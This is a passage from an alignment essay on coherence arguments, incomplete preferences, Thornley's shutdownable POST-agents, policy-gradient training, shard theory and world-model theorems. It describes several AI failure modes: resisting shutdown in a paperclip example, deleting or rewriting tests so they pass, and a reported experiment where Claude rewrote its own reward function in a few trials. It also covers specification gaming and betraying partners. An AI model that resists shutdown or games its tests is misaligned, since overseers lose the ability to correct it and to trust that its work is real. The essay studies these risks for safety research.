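Yudkowsky shows how this contradiction can lose a person money. A switch selects either the certain million or the 90 per cent chance of $5 million, and it starts on the certain million. A coin toss will decide whether the person gets to play. Before the toss, she is choosing between a 50 per cent chance of $1 million and a 45 per cent chance of $5 million, so she pays a cent to move the switch to the gamble. If she wins the toss, she can now have a million for certain, so she pays another cent to move the switch back, having spent two cents to return it to where it started.

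However, she loses the two cents only if she acts without a plan. If she foresees that she will switch back, she can leave the switch alone. If she can stick to a decision, she can pay one cent for the gamble and then refuse to switch back. Much of the dispute about coherence arguments is over whether a capable agent would avoid such losses through memory and planning or by making its preferences coherent.

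Yudkowsky doesn't think that any agent will be perfectly coherent, because checking every possibility usually takes too much computation. He claims that a machine much more capable than we are will look coherent to us, because we won't be able to see whatever waste remains in its behaviour. This seems reasonable for the agents he has in mind, but it doesn't apply to trained policies whose users regularly catch them wasting effort.

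### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

In a footnote, Yudkowsky calls his examples intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist, and says that they are not proofs. The theorem that people most often cite comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability for each. The notation pX + (1 − p)Z means lottery X with probability p and lottery Z otherwise. There are four axioms:

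- Completeness: for any X and Y, the agent prefers X to Y, prefers Y to X, or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, then it prefers pX + (1 − p)Z to pY + (1 − p)Z, for any Z and any p strictly between 0 and 1.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then it prefers some mixture of X and Z to Y, and prefers Y to some other mixture of X and Z.

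An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility.

The earlier coding agent with ten failing tests shows where utilities come from. We assign fixing all ten tests a utility of 1 and fixing none a utility of 0. To find the utility of fixing eight, we offer the agent a choice between fixing eight for certain and a gamble that fixes all ten with probability p and none otherwise. When p is close to 1 the agent takes the gamble, and when p is close to 0 it takes the eight. The axioms guarantee a single value of p at which it is indifferent, and that value is the utility of fixing eight. For an agent that only counts fixed tests, it is 0.8. Completeness ensures that the agent can rank the options in each comparison, and transitivity ensures that the rankings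 fit on one scale. Independence lets us replace fixing eight for certain with the equivalent gamble inside any larger lottery, which is why the agent ends up multiplying utilities by probabilities.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem shows that preferences satisfying its axioms can be represented as maximizing expected utility. Whether an agent that violates the axioms suffers for it is a separate question. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley 2023) reviews the results cited for the claim that agents who don't maximize expected utility follow dominated strategies, and finds that none of them establishes it. Some, like this one, are representation theorems. Others, such as the Dutch book arguments, show that a gambler whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability will accept bets that guarantee a loss, but they don't constrain what the gambler wants. Abraham Wald's complete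 class theorem, which Yudkowsky considers the real argument, does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

Rohin Shah replied to Thornley with a small theorem. Suppose a function lists how much an agent would pay to move from any possible world to any other. If no closed loop of moves earns a trader money, the agent's preferences can't be circular. Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that having noncircular preferences is a much weaker condition than having an expected-utility function. Shah's function also assumes completeness, since it has an entry for every pair of worlds. They ended up agreeing about the mathematics and disagreeing mainly about whether anyone had been making a serious mistake.

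The philosopher Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book gives a money pump for each of the four axioms, but Thornley notes that the pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume that the agent's preferences are complete.

### An agent that can't compare everything

Thornley illustrates incomplete preferences with a choice between a Fabergé egg (A) and a long-lost wedding album (B). Someone might prefer neither. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it to the album, but the dollar may well not change her mind, even though she would take the egg with a dollar (A+) over the egg alone. She prefers A+ to A, and B is comparable to neither. No utility function fits these preferences, because treating B as tied with both would require U(A+) = U(B) = U(A), while preferring A+ to A requires U(A+) > U(A).

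She seems easy to exploit. Suppose she holds A+ and a trader offers her B. She doesn't prefer A+ to B, so she might accept. The trader then offers A for B, and she might accept that too. If she makes both trades, she has gone from A+ to A and lost a dollar.

But her preferences never forced her to accept either trade. Thornley proposes that she never choose anything worse than an option she has already turned down. She turned down A+ when she took the album, and A is worse than A+, so she refuses the second trade. This rule could make her choose against her own preferences only if she had turned down A+ and then faced a choice between A and something she likes even less. Everything on offer would then be worse than A+, so she would have kept A+ if she had known the offers in advance. The proof that the rule never conflicts with her preferences assumes that she does know them in advance and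 can reason backward from the end. When an agent loses out because the offers surprised it, Thornley attributes the loss to its ignorance rather than its preferences.

An agent that refuses to swap B (the album) for A (the plain egg) does not necessarily prefer B to A. Another person with the same tastes, who started with the album and was never offered A+, could accept the plain egg without ending up worse off than she might have been. Both are holding the same album and considering the same egg, but only the first has a reason to refuse, so no single utility function over what they end up owning fits both.

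Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proves a more general result using a choice rule adapted from Bradley (2015). Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* argues that rationality doesn't require complete preferences or even transitive ones. It is enough that no cycle of preferences contains a strict preference. Petersen's agent looks at whole plans, discards the unacceptable ones, and picks any remaining plan that none of the others beat at an earlier point. An agent that reasons backward from the end in this way never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even under uncertainty. The same holds for an agent that makes a new plan at every step, as long as the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards.

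### Would such an agent complete its own preferences?

Wentworth (2019) also defended incomplete preferences in *Why Subagents?*. His example was an agent that never trades an anchovy pizza for a mushroom pizza, or the reverse. Wentworth and Lorell (2023) retracted the defence in *Why Not Subagents?*. They argue that such an agent can make a contract with itself, or modify itself, to make its preferences more complete, and that it then does strictly better even by its original preferences.

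Nau shows in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* that dropping completeness from a standard set of axioms leaves an agent with a set of expected-utility functions instead of one. The agent prefers X to Y only if every function in the set ranks X higher. In the egg example, one function ranks the egg above the album and another ranks the album above the egg, but both rank more dollars above fewer.

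Here is a simple case of the kind that should worry such a committee. It has two members, and a coin toss will decide which of two offers it receives. The first offer is worth 10 to member one and costs member two 1. The second offer does the reverse. If each member can veto any trade, the committee refuses whichever offer arrives. But before the toss, its plans compare as follows:

| Plan | Member one expects | Member two expects |
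|---|---|---|
| Refuse both offers | 0 | 0 |
| Accept both offers | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Accept only the first | 5 | −0.5 |
| Accept only the second | −0.5 | 5 |

Both members prefer accepting both offers to refusing both, so Wentworth and Lorell are right that an agent that vetoes everything forgoes gains. A planning agent of the kind Petersen describes would therefore never choose to refuse both. But none of the other three plans is better for both members than another, so the agent may choose any of them. Avoiding waste rules out one of the four plans, but it doesn't determine how the agent should weigh its members against each other.

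These agents can be hard to tell apart from maximizers, because each of the three remaining plans is one that an ordinary maximizer would choose. A maximizer that weighs the members equally accepts both offers, while one that cares almost entirely about member one accepts only the first. A single run of the agent may therefore be consistent with maximizing some utility function. To distinguish the two, we would have to run the agent many times from the same starting point and find that it settles on different plans.

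Petersen doesn't think the resemblance amounts to completing the agent's preferences. Suppose a hungry and thirsty mule can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking toward the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it still had no preference when it set off. Petersen does find that an agent's preferences can become more complete when options turn up that it had never considered. The number of options it can't compare permanently limits how much more complete they become, and some gaps remain however many choices it faces.

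### Incomplete preferences on purpose

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes using gaps like these. POST stands for "preferences only between same-length trajectories", where a trajectory is a possible life of the agent and its length is the number of steps before somebody shuts the agent down. Such an agent might prefer more money in its user's bank account to less when comparing lives of the same length, but no sum of money would make it prefer a life of one length to a life of another. Thornley defines preferences by behaviour, so an agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random.

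To make the test hard, Thornley considers an agent that wants only paperclips. It can resist being shut down, which costs it a paperclip now but makes it likely to survive for a second step:

| Choice | Shut down after one step | Shut down after two steps | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip (90% likely) | 3 paperclips (10% likely) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 paperclips (10% likely) | 2 paperclips (90% likely) | 1.8 |

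An agent that maximizes expected paperclips resists shutdown. Thornley's agent compares resisting with allowing shutdown separately for each length of time it might run. If it runs for one step, allowing shutdown gives it 1 paperclip instead of 0, and if it runs for two, 3 instead of 2, so it allows shutdown. Resisting would increase its expected number of paperclips only by making a longer run more likely, and it has no preference for a longer run.

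The proof assumes that the agent won't give anything up to shift probability between outcomes when it has no preference between them. Thornley expects this of any competent agent. For example, if you like all the flavours at an ice-cream shop equally and a spinning wheel picks yours, you won't bribe the staff to bias the wheel. The proof also covers only cases where the agent must give something up to resist. The agent can keep the gaps in its preferences and still avoid money pumps by making plans and sticking to them. Some philosophers consider that irrational, but Thornley replies that an engineer only needs this behaviour to be possible.

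Under this proposal, an agent with gaps in its preferences over whole trajectories can still act very much like an expected-utility maximizer in deployment, but without the dangerous incentive to influence when it shuts down. Every action a competent agent takes leaves some chance of every trajectory length, so it never has to choose between a trajectory that is certain to be short and one that is certain to be long. Thornley says that its preferences in deployment are therefore complete. Given some further conditions, it maximizes expected utility while ignoring its own influence on when it shuts down. In the paperclip example, allowing shutdown comes out exactly one paperclip ahead under any fixed pair of weights on the two trajectory lengths.

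Thornley proposes training the agent by lowering its reward for repeatedly choosing the same length and hiding its earlier choices from it, so that its best strategy is to choose lengths at random. He reports that he and his co-authors have made this work in some simple reinforcement learning agents. Those agents are much simpler than one built on a large language model, but the result is some evidence that training can produce the gaps.

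### What the utility function is about

Even if every capable agent satisfied all four axioms, it wouldn't follow that such agents gather resources or resist shutdown, because a utility function over whole histories can fit any behaviour, as Shah's twitching robot showed. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, Shah adds that a system could in principle be intelligent without having goals, if it predicted the future very well but never used its predictions to choose an action. He also notes that Omohundro's argument starts with systems that already have goals. Shah told Thornley that he thinks there are plausible reasons to expect AI systems to be goal-directed, but that coherence arguments are not among them.

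A less exotic possibility is a utility function that covers the agent's actions as well as their results. If the coding agent's utility depends only on its final list of failing tests, deleting a test is as good as repairing the program. Now suppose the agent gets 10 units of utility for an empty list and loses 100 for deleting a test. It still satisfies the axioms and nobody can pump money out of it, but it won't delete tests. Coherence arguments give no reason to expect the first utility function rather than the second.

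The utility function can also cover only a small part of the world. A chess program compares only legal moves. Even if it is unbeatable at chess, it has no tendency to distract its opponent or take over more computers, because it never evaluates those options. Ignoring them isn't irrational, since the program has no preferences about anything outside the game and so can't lose anything there.

A narrow domain is a stronger protection than a bounded objective. An agent that gets a utility of 1 if all ten tests pass and 0 otherwise can't do better than 1, but it can always try to raise the probability of success from 99 per cent to 99.9 per cent, and more computers might help. If effort also reduces its utility, it has a reason to stop. For example, it would skip a check that raises the probability of success by 0.0005 but takes effort that reduces utility by 0.001.

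These safer utility functions may be harder to train into a policy. It is usually easier to measure whether the tests pass than whether each action along the way was acceptable, and a penalty for deleting tests doesn't cover rewriting them so that they always pass. This argument might be right, but it concerns the difficulty of training and supervision and has very little to do with money pumps.

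### Does training ever punish incoherence?

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, thinks that Shah's objection proves less than people assume. Coherence can matter without ruling out any behaviour, because it may still make some behaviour much more likely. An observer may be able to invent a utility function that fits a wasteful agent, but this doesn't help the agent if it is failing by its actual internal preferences.

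Her example is an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, and then accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. The user ends up paying $6 for a membership without mornings. Suppose the assistant is driven by a desire for better gym access and a desire to save money, with strengths that vary from one comparison to the next. Then it is wasting money by its own standards, even though an observer could say that it wanted exactly this sequence of purchases. This gives it a reason to change. Its developers have a similar reason to change it, and a competitor that didn't waste the money would have an advantage.

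Grace also expects agents to stay recognizable as they become more coherent. If an agent will trade anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one, she thinks it is more likely to settle on a rate of about twelve than to start wanting some elaborate sequence of trades. This is plausible, and it suggests that training is unlikely to produce the twitching robot. But a range of acceptable rates closely resembles one of Thornley's gaps, and an agent that remembers what it has turned down can keep the gap without losing anything.

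She doesn't claim to know how strong the force is. Humans still fall for the Allais paradox after hundreds of thousands of years, so the force can't be overwhelming. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* adds that the force may not act on a system that has no preferences its own choices could frustrate.

For a trained policy, pressure toward coherence has to come mostly through reward, and reward falls only when the policy wastes something the reward measures in a situation that training includes. In Thornley's example, a robot fetching coffee can choose at random between two identical cups, and its user will be happy with either. If the robot bribes the barista to hand it the right-hand cup, it wastes the user's money, and training will discourage the bribe. Likewise, training that penalized fuel use would stop the boat controller from overshooting,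 but it would still be a proportional controller.

Thornley also gives a reason to expect ordinary training to produce complete preferences. In the standard mathematical setting for reinforcement learning, where the agent can always tell what state it is in, some best policy involves no randomness. An agent fully trained to that policy may make one fixed choice in each state, which counts as having complete preferences under his behavioural definition. Completeness in this sense is a weak condition, since a thermostat also makes one fixed choice at each temperature.

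Whether training pushes a policy toward one utility function for all its tasks depends on whether those tasks compete for the same resources. Suppose a coding agent will spend up to 10 cents of computing time to fix one more bug in one project and up to 50 cents in another. If the developers score both projects together under a single budget, the agent is making the hospital administrator's mistake, because moving 50 cents from the second project to the first would lose one bug fix and gain about five. Training would tend to bring the two spending limits together. If the developers score each project separately, and a bug fix in the second earns five times the reward, then each limit is right for its own project and training would not push them together.

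Coherence arguments give us some reason to expect a well-trained policy to trade off time, money and risk at steady rates within the kind of job it was trained on, and across jobs if it learned to manage them from a common budget. They don't show whether a policy trained on thousands of separately scored jobs uses the same rates for all of them or different rates for each. If the rates differ and a user later gives the agent one budget for two projects, it may waste money on one of them until it notices the mismatch or somebody retrains it.

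## Does training favour context-triggered controllers or general maximizers?

Training changes a policy in small steps, each based on a limited batch of episodes. Whether the policy ends up with one set of trade-offs for all its tasks or a separate set for each depends largely on how much a step based on some tasks changes its behaviour on others.

### The policy-gradient update

The simplest family of methods for training a policy by reward is called policy gradient. The policy gives each possible action a probability. The algorithm runs it for a batch of episodes and then adjusts the network's numbers, written θ:

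θ ← θ + α × Σ A(s, a) × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here s is a situation the policy met, a is the action it took there, and α sets the size of the adjustment. The sum runs over every step in the batch. ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction to change θ to make that action more likely in that situation. The advantage, A(s, a), is how much better the action turned out than the policy's average from the same situation. OpenAI's *Part 3*, an introduction to policy optimization, shows that an action's score needs to include only the rewards that come after it, and that subtracting the average makes the update less noisy without changing its expected value.

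Suppose a coding agent meets a failing test and is equally likely to edit the code or ask the user for help. Editing earns a reward of 1 and asking earns 0, so the average reward is 0.5. If the agent edits, the advantage is +0.5. In a toy policy with one adjustable number per action, a single update with α = 1 raises the probability of editing from 50 to 62 per cent. If the agent asks instead, the advantage is −0.5, and the update makes asking less likely by the same amount. Once the agent edits nearly every time, the average reward is close to 1, so editing is barely better than average and the updates shrink towards zero.

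The update makes an action more likely in a situation if above-average reward followed it there, and less likely if below-average reward did. If the policy were a table with a separate entry for each situation, nothing else would change. But a neural network uses the same weights in every situation, so the update also changes what it does wherever its internal processing is similar. The agent may now edit more readily when a compiler reports an error, and perhaps also when a user only wanted an explanation. How far the change spreads depends on the features the network already uses, which the equation doesn't specify.

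### Reward as reinforcement

Reward enters the update equation only as a multiplier on the change to the network's weights. The policy need not observe reward or contain an estimate of it. Turner (2022) concludes in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward strengthens the computations that led to it and does not automatically become the policy's goal. He defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without getting reward.

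Turner's main example is a robot whose trainer presses a button each time the robot puts trash in a can. Each press triggers an update that strengthens the computations active in the robot's network at that moment, which are mostly about where the trash is and how to grip it. Even if the robot later learns that the button causes the updates, Turner sees no reason for it to seize the button, because its training has never strengthened plans to get the button pressed.

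Training selects for policies that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If a robot earns reward exactly when trash lands in the can, the rewards cannot favour a robot that aims for reward over one that aims to get trash into the can. Similarly, evolution selected for reproductive success but produced people who mostly pursue other things. Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will converge on the policy with the most reward, but they require it to try every action, and a robot in the real world would soon destroy itself if it tried each one even once.

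In a 2026 talk on reward in natural agents, de Font Reaulx separates two demands that theorists make of reward. It should be simple enough to serve as an innate learning signal, and be what the agent is basically trying to get. The policy-gradient equation requires only the first.

Turner's argument is narrower than his title suggests, since a note he added in 2023 limits it to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy without learning a separate model of the environment to plan with. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer gwern disputed the general claim, arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. A game-playing program that searches through future positions for a win is a fairly clear example, because it uses an estimate of its training objective to choose every move.

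Turner has also withdrawn one of his reasons for doubting that trained systems will seek reward. In 2022 he thought that reward-seeking would have to take hold early in training, when a system wouldn't yet know what reward was. In a follow-up on his website, TurnTrout, he points out that language models have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so the updates may strengthen thoughts about reward that the models already have. He now considers reward optimization more likely than he did, but he still predicts that standard training won't produce it spontaneously.

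Turner cites an Anthropic experiment that tried to lead its model Claude, step by step, into rewriting its own reward function. Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. Turner distinguishes this from specification gaming, such as writing a test's expected answers into a program, which he agrees is common. The low rate is good evidence against one blatant form of reward-seeking in the model tested. It is weaker evidence about motives, because a model that did ordinary work for the sake of reward would look the same. Turner acknowledges that nobody can yet reliably test why a model took a given action.

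A policy that doesn't maximize reward might still maximize something else. Turner suggests that an intelligent trash-collecting robot would leave the button alone because pressing it would change what the robot cares about, and less trash would then get put away. This is how a maximizer of clean floors would reason, whereas a thermostat does nothing to protect its setpoint. To get from Turner's argument to the controller view, we need a reason to think that what training strengthens stays tied to particular situations.

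### Shards

Shard theory, which Turner developed with Quintin Pope, offers such a reason. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, describes human values as influences on decisions that past reward has formed and particular contexts activate. For example, when a person tells a joke and sees a friend smile, her brain's reward system strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, and she acquires an influence, or shard, that becomes active around friends. If policy networks learn in a similar way, we should expect them to contain many such influences and no single goal behind them. On a 2023 episode of AXRP, Pope was asked whether superhuman AI would coherently optimize one utility function or have a jumble of desires that different contexts set off.

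A shard can be more sophisticated than a thermostat, because it can favour whole plans, and several shards can be active at once. One simple way to write this down is that the policy picks the plan p with the highest total

Σ wᵢ(c) × vᵢ(p)

where vᵢ(p) is how strongly shard i favours the plan and wᵢ(c) is how active that shard is in context c. If the weights were the same in every context, the total would work as a utility function and the policy would be a maximizer. Shard theory's claim is that the weights change with the context.

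Suppose a coding agent has one shard for finishing the job and another for keeping the user informed. Fixing a bug silently scores 3 with the first and 0 with the second, while stopping to explain scores 1 with each. With equal weights, the silent fix wins 3 to 2. If a message from the user triples the second shard's weight, explaining wins 4 to 3.

A maximizer could make the same two choices if explanations are worth more when a user is there to read them. But the two kinds of agent should behave differently before the user returns, because a maximizer that expects the return has a reason to keep notes while it works alone, whereas an agent that becomes concerned for the user only when a message arrives does not.

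The theory's weak point is its assumption that learning stays local. Bose (2024), in *Shard Theory*, compares the theory with research on human learning and finds that it resembles conditioning, in which a cue comes to trigger a response, but leaves out top-down influences that may make the learning of values less local. Turner's essay raises a similar difficulty for networks. If training covers a broad range of tasks, such as solving mazes and writing sonnets, each task strengthens its own routines only occasionally, while every task could strengthen a routine for pursuing reward. With 1,000 equally common tasks, a routine that helps with all of them would take part in 1,000 times as many updates as one that helps with a single task. The same arithmetic favours the routine "work out what the user wants and do that", which is general but doesn't commit the agent to any fixed goal.

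### The red-seeking lander

Barnett's *Malign generalization without internal search* gives a concrete picture of a policy made of context-triggered parts. He imagines training a policy to land a spacecraft in a simple simulator. The true landing pad is the ground between two flags, but during training it is also always red, and the policy learns to rely on the colour. Its program might be:

| Where the red ground is | Left thruster | Right thruster |
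|---|---|---|
| To the left | 45% | 50% |
| To the right | 50% | 45% |
| Directly below | 35% | 35% |

The policy consists entirely of this table, which contains no candidate plans and no score for comparing them. If somebody paints the pad blue and a crater red, the lander will steer competently into the crater. An observer could say that the lander is mistaken about where the pad is, but Barnett thinks this projects human qualities onto it, and that describing the lander as having goals that conflict with ours works equally well. A commenter replied that attributing goals to the lander is probably a projection too. The lander will not correct itself by learning more about the world, because it already locates the red ground accurately.

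Barnett's lander example is similar to Hubinger and colleagues' maze with red doors, except that the lander does no internal search. A policy can therefore pursue the wrong target skilfully without being a maximizer in their sense. Experiments, such as those with the video game CoinRun, can test whether real networks fail like this.

Barnett thinks the same structure could support much more capable agents. The outer loop would recognize the situation and call a suitable routine, and some routines, such as "compute the fastest route to Paris", could search extensively. Evan Hubinger commented on the post that this is just optimization in which a switch selects the objective. He considers such piecewise objectives natural and fairly easy to interpret. Barnett replied with the example of a person instructed to become a doctor if a coin lands heads and a lawyer if it lands tails. Describing her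 as maximizing the probability of being a doctor in heads-worlds and a lawyer in tails-worlds adds nothing to the instructions.

I think, in the terms used so far, that each of them is right about a different part of the agent.

The route-finding routine adapts when a road closes, so a goal predicts its behaviour well. The switch that calls the routine does not compare Paris with any alternative, so a list of triggers describes it better. How much this distinction matters depends on how much of the behaviour the general routine controls. A commenter under the post sketched an agent with two reflexes, one for pain and one for attractive mates, and a third branch that searches for the best action in every other case. This agent is a maximizer nearly all the time, even though its program begins with a switch.

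Hubinger was more concerned about switches that depend on the agent's own optimization. He thought these might occur in humans and would be much harder to untangle. He also expected only systems that search to have skills robust enough to pose a serious risk, but said he was quite uncertain.

### Would homeostatic agents stay homeostatic?

In 2025, people who study alignment debated online what happens to drives that switch on and off as agents become more capable. One side expected capable agents to be homeostatic. Such an agent notices that its water is low, writes an article to earn money, buys water and stops. It might betray a partner who prevents it from getting water, but the partner can predict this. A paperclip maximizer might cooperate for decades and then betray its partner because it forecasts that doing so will produce 0.01 per cent more paperclips. The side that expected homeostatic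 agents asked what pressure would turn such an agent into a maximizer.

Critics replied that if the agent also acts to prevent future shortages, it has a reason to secure water indefinitely, and they would call it really a maximizer. They argued that an agent that only corrects shortages as they arise will be bad at steering distant parts of the world, so it won't be powerful. A careful designer might build a highly skilled agent with modest aims, but the critics doubted that a crude selection process would.

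The defenders replied that an agent can anticipate trouble without minimizing the chance of it. Suppose an agent acts whenever it forecasts more than a 5 per cent chance of running out of water. If buying a tank reduces the chance from 20 to 4 per cent, the agent stops there. An agent that minimized the chance would buy a second tank. The threshold also removes the incentive to keep raising the probability of success, which was noted earlier for bounded objectives.

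This answers the dilemma as stated, but how much the agent gathers depends on how far ahead it looks. If the 5 per cent limit applies to the coming year, the agent can tolerate a 5 per cent risk every year. If it applies to the whole of the next fifty years, the yearly risk has to be about 0.1 per cent, which could require much more water and protection. An agent with a long enough horizon might gather nearly as many resources as a maximizer before it stopped.

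The critics also said that a maximizer's goal can be as complicated as human happiness, and that the danger comes from how hard it pursues the goal. They pointed to people who devote everything to becoming billionaires or winning wars. The defenders pointed to landlords who would stop renting out rooms if they had all the money they could use, and to governing parties that want a majority but not every vote. They conceded that some corporations seem to want more money however much they have. Humans don't fit either side's case neatly, but they do count against the claim that crude selection can't combine skill with limited aims, since evolution produced many capable people who aren't trying to maximize anything in particular.

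The two sides also debated competition among agents, in which those that try hardest to survive may come to predominate. The defenders agreed, but argued that an agent can try to survive without an unlimited goal, which would only burden it. They thought homeostatic agents would also attract more trading partners, because others could more easily predict when they would break an agreement. The critics thought maximizers could build institutions that let them cooperate. Neither side had data, and much of the debate concerns a world of independent agents, whereas today developers choose which models to train and run.

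The critics' point about exploitability seems stronger. Anyone who knows an agent's triggers can set them off or tamper with the signals it keeps in range. The defenders correctly replied that an adversary can also exploit any gap between a maximizer's model and the world, but the predictability that makes a homeostatic agent a good partner also makes it easy to manipulate. An agent that guards a network against intruders would need to respond to attacks that no existing trigger covers, so developers who want such an agent have a reason to train for more general responses.

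The last dispute was about how a network would acquire a long-term goal. One critic expected a large network to contain circuits for both long-term goals and context-triggered drives, and expected the long-term circuits to determine any decision that matters only in the long term. The defenders asked what gradient would produce those circuits. The policy-gradient equation partly supports their doubt. If a long-term goal and a set of drives lead to the same action in 9,999 episodes out of 10,000, reward can favour one over the other only in the remaining episode, and a benefit that arrives after the episode ends is never counted in the sum of rewards. But the equation doesn't favour the drives in the other 9,999 episodes either, so the outcome there depends on which is easier for the network to learn.

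### The case for generality

The best reason to expect training to produce something more general than stored responses is that they can't cover a wide enough range of long tasks. In a small world with 20 states, there are 20⁵, or 3.2 million, tasks that consist of visiting five states in a given order. A policy that stored a separate response for each would be enormous, and it would have no response for a task it hadn't practised.

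However, it could do all of these jobs without planning. A table that lists the best action for every combination of current state and next destination has only 400 entries, and a controller can use it to take the destinations one at a time. The number of jobs therefore favours reusable parts, but not necessarily search. The table is not enough on its own when a job offers alternatives, such as "visit A and then B, or C and then D, before the deadline", because the best first move depends on which whole route is more likely to succeed. A coding agent faces a choice like this whenever it must choose between repairing a module and replacing it.

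Hubinger and colleagues argued that such tasks favour internal search, because a short search procedure can replace a long list of responses and will also work in new situations. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* objects that search uses computing time and memory that the network could have used for a better policy without search. It argues that when these resources are fixed, gradient descent doesn't favour short programs strongly enough to outweigh this disadvantage. The post allows that training might still favour control, including hierarchies of controllers. The objection is good for a network that must answer in one pass, but weaker for a language-model agent that can write out several plans and compare them before it acts, since the agent can use more computation on harder problems. Researchers can investigate whether networks also plan internally by examining their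 activity.

### What a general agent must know

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a related result about knowledge. They assume an environment with a finite number of states, at least two actions, and transition probabilities that stay fixed over time. The agent sees the state fully and can get from any state to any other. It receives a goal, which is either a sequence of up to n sub-goals or a choice between such sequences. For every such goal, its probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent.

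Let P be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Richens and colleagues show that one can work out an estimate P̂ from the agent's policy alone, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof gives the agent either-or goals. For example, a robot might have to predict how often a door that sometimes sticks will open in 100 pushes, and then push it 100 times. It first steps left to predict that the door will open at most k times, or right to predict more than k, and it succeeds if the prediction is correct. A competent robot picks the likelier prediction. If its choice switches from right to left when k reaches about 70, the door opens roughly 70 per cent of the time, and the robot's policy contained that information.

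The bound tightens as goals get longer. For P = 0.5 and an agent that succeeds 90 per cent as often as the best possible one, the error is at most 0.075 when n is 101 and 0.024 when n is 1,001. At n = 2 the bound is above 0.7 even for a perfect agent, which is too loose to be informative. A capable agent may also know very little about unlikely events, because if P is 0.01 and n is 101, the error can be 0.015, which is larger than P itself.

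Short-sighted agents are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals that its first action must achieve immediately, nobody can recover even partial information about the probabilities from its policy. Intuitively, such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely that action is to work. A thermostat is short-sighted in roughly this way, so the theorem gives no reason to expect that it has a world model.

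They also tested the method on agents in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's main assumption. The average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents mastered longer goals. This suggests the result doesn't require agents to be competent at every goal, although the world was far smaller than anything a language-model agent deals with.

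*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to policies that act partly at random and to worlds that the agent can't fully see. It also points out that the goals in the original proof don't require the agent to move around intelligently, only to tell which of two events is more likely when it moves at random. As the example of the robot at the door shows, these goals are more like bets than tasks. If every state looks the same to the agent, its best policy may not depend on the probabilities, so there may be no model to recover.

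### Why a world model doesn't make a maximizer

The theorem shows that the policy contains the information, but not how the policy uses it. Richens and colleagues state that the theorem doesn't show that the agent plans. A homeostatic agent that forecasts its water supply also needs a world model, and it stops when the forecast is good enough.

The agent can also have an accurate model of its world while being far from maximizing anything. Suppose it succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, so that δ is 0.9. If it achieves this rate on goals with 10,001 steps, the error for P = 0.5 is at most 0.022.

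At the other extreme, an agent with δ = 0 maximizes the probability of success at each goal, which is equivalent to maximizing expected utility when success is worth 1 and failure 0. But the theorem assumes this rather than proving it, and only for one goal at a time. The goal comes from outside the agent, which would bring about the opposite result equally well if asked. The theorem doesn't cover what the agent does when nobody has given it a goal. An agent could therefore be close to a perfect maximizer within each job and still have no utility function that governs all of them, much like Barnett's agent, which has a switch on the outside and search within.

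Richens and colleagues contrast their result with Leonard Savage's representation theorem, which starts from axioms of rationality and derives a utility function and beliefs. Those beliefs need not be true, and an observer may be able to assign some even to a policy that acts at random. The new theorem assumes competence instead of rationality and recovers facts about the real environment. It therefore supports the claim that general agents know a great deal, but adds no support for the claim that they have one overall goal.

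### Longer tasks and heavier training

Longer training episodes favour longer-term planning because the policy-gradient sum covers more of the future. If a coding agent earns its reward only when a program works after several hours, the update can strengthen early actions that helped much later, such as keeping notes or saving part of the budget for testing. Many kinds of job reward these habits, so they are good candidates for general routines. This supplies some of the gradient that the defenders of homeostatic agents asked about, but only toward goals that last as long as an episode. A policy might also plan this way for goals that outlast its job, though training would not have rewarded it for doing so. Penalties for long answers instead favour stopping early.

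The starting point also matters, because a language model has learned from a vast amount of human writing before reinforcement learning begins. Under Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a hypothesis published in 2026, the language model simulates a character, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the system behaves. On this account, reinforcement learning mostly refines a character the model could already play. That character may be consistent across contexts, as a helpful person is, without maximizing anything.

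Anthropic is unsure how complete this account is, and asks whether later training also gives models goals that don't belong to the character. It reports that this training grew substantially in scale during 2025 and expects further growth. It worries that longer and more intensive training could make models less like the characters they learned from text. If so, conclusions drawn from lightly trained assistants may not apply to agents trained for much longer with rewards on long tasks.

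## Has planning been found inside trained networks?

To tell a policy that plans from one that has stored good responses, researchers look at a network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way from an observation to an action. They usually start with a probe, a small separate classifier that takes some of these numbers and guesses a fact about the situation or about what the agent will do later. A linear probe gives each possible answer k a score,

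score(k) = w(k) · g

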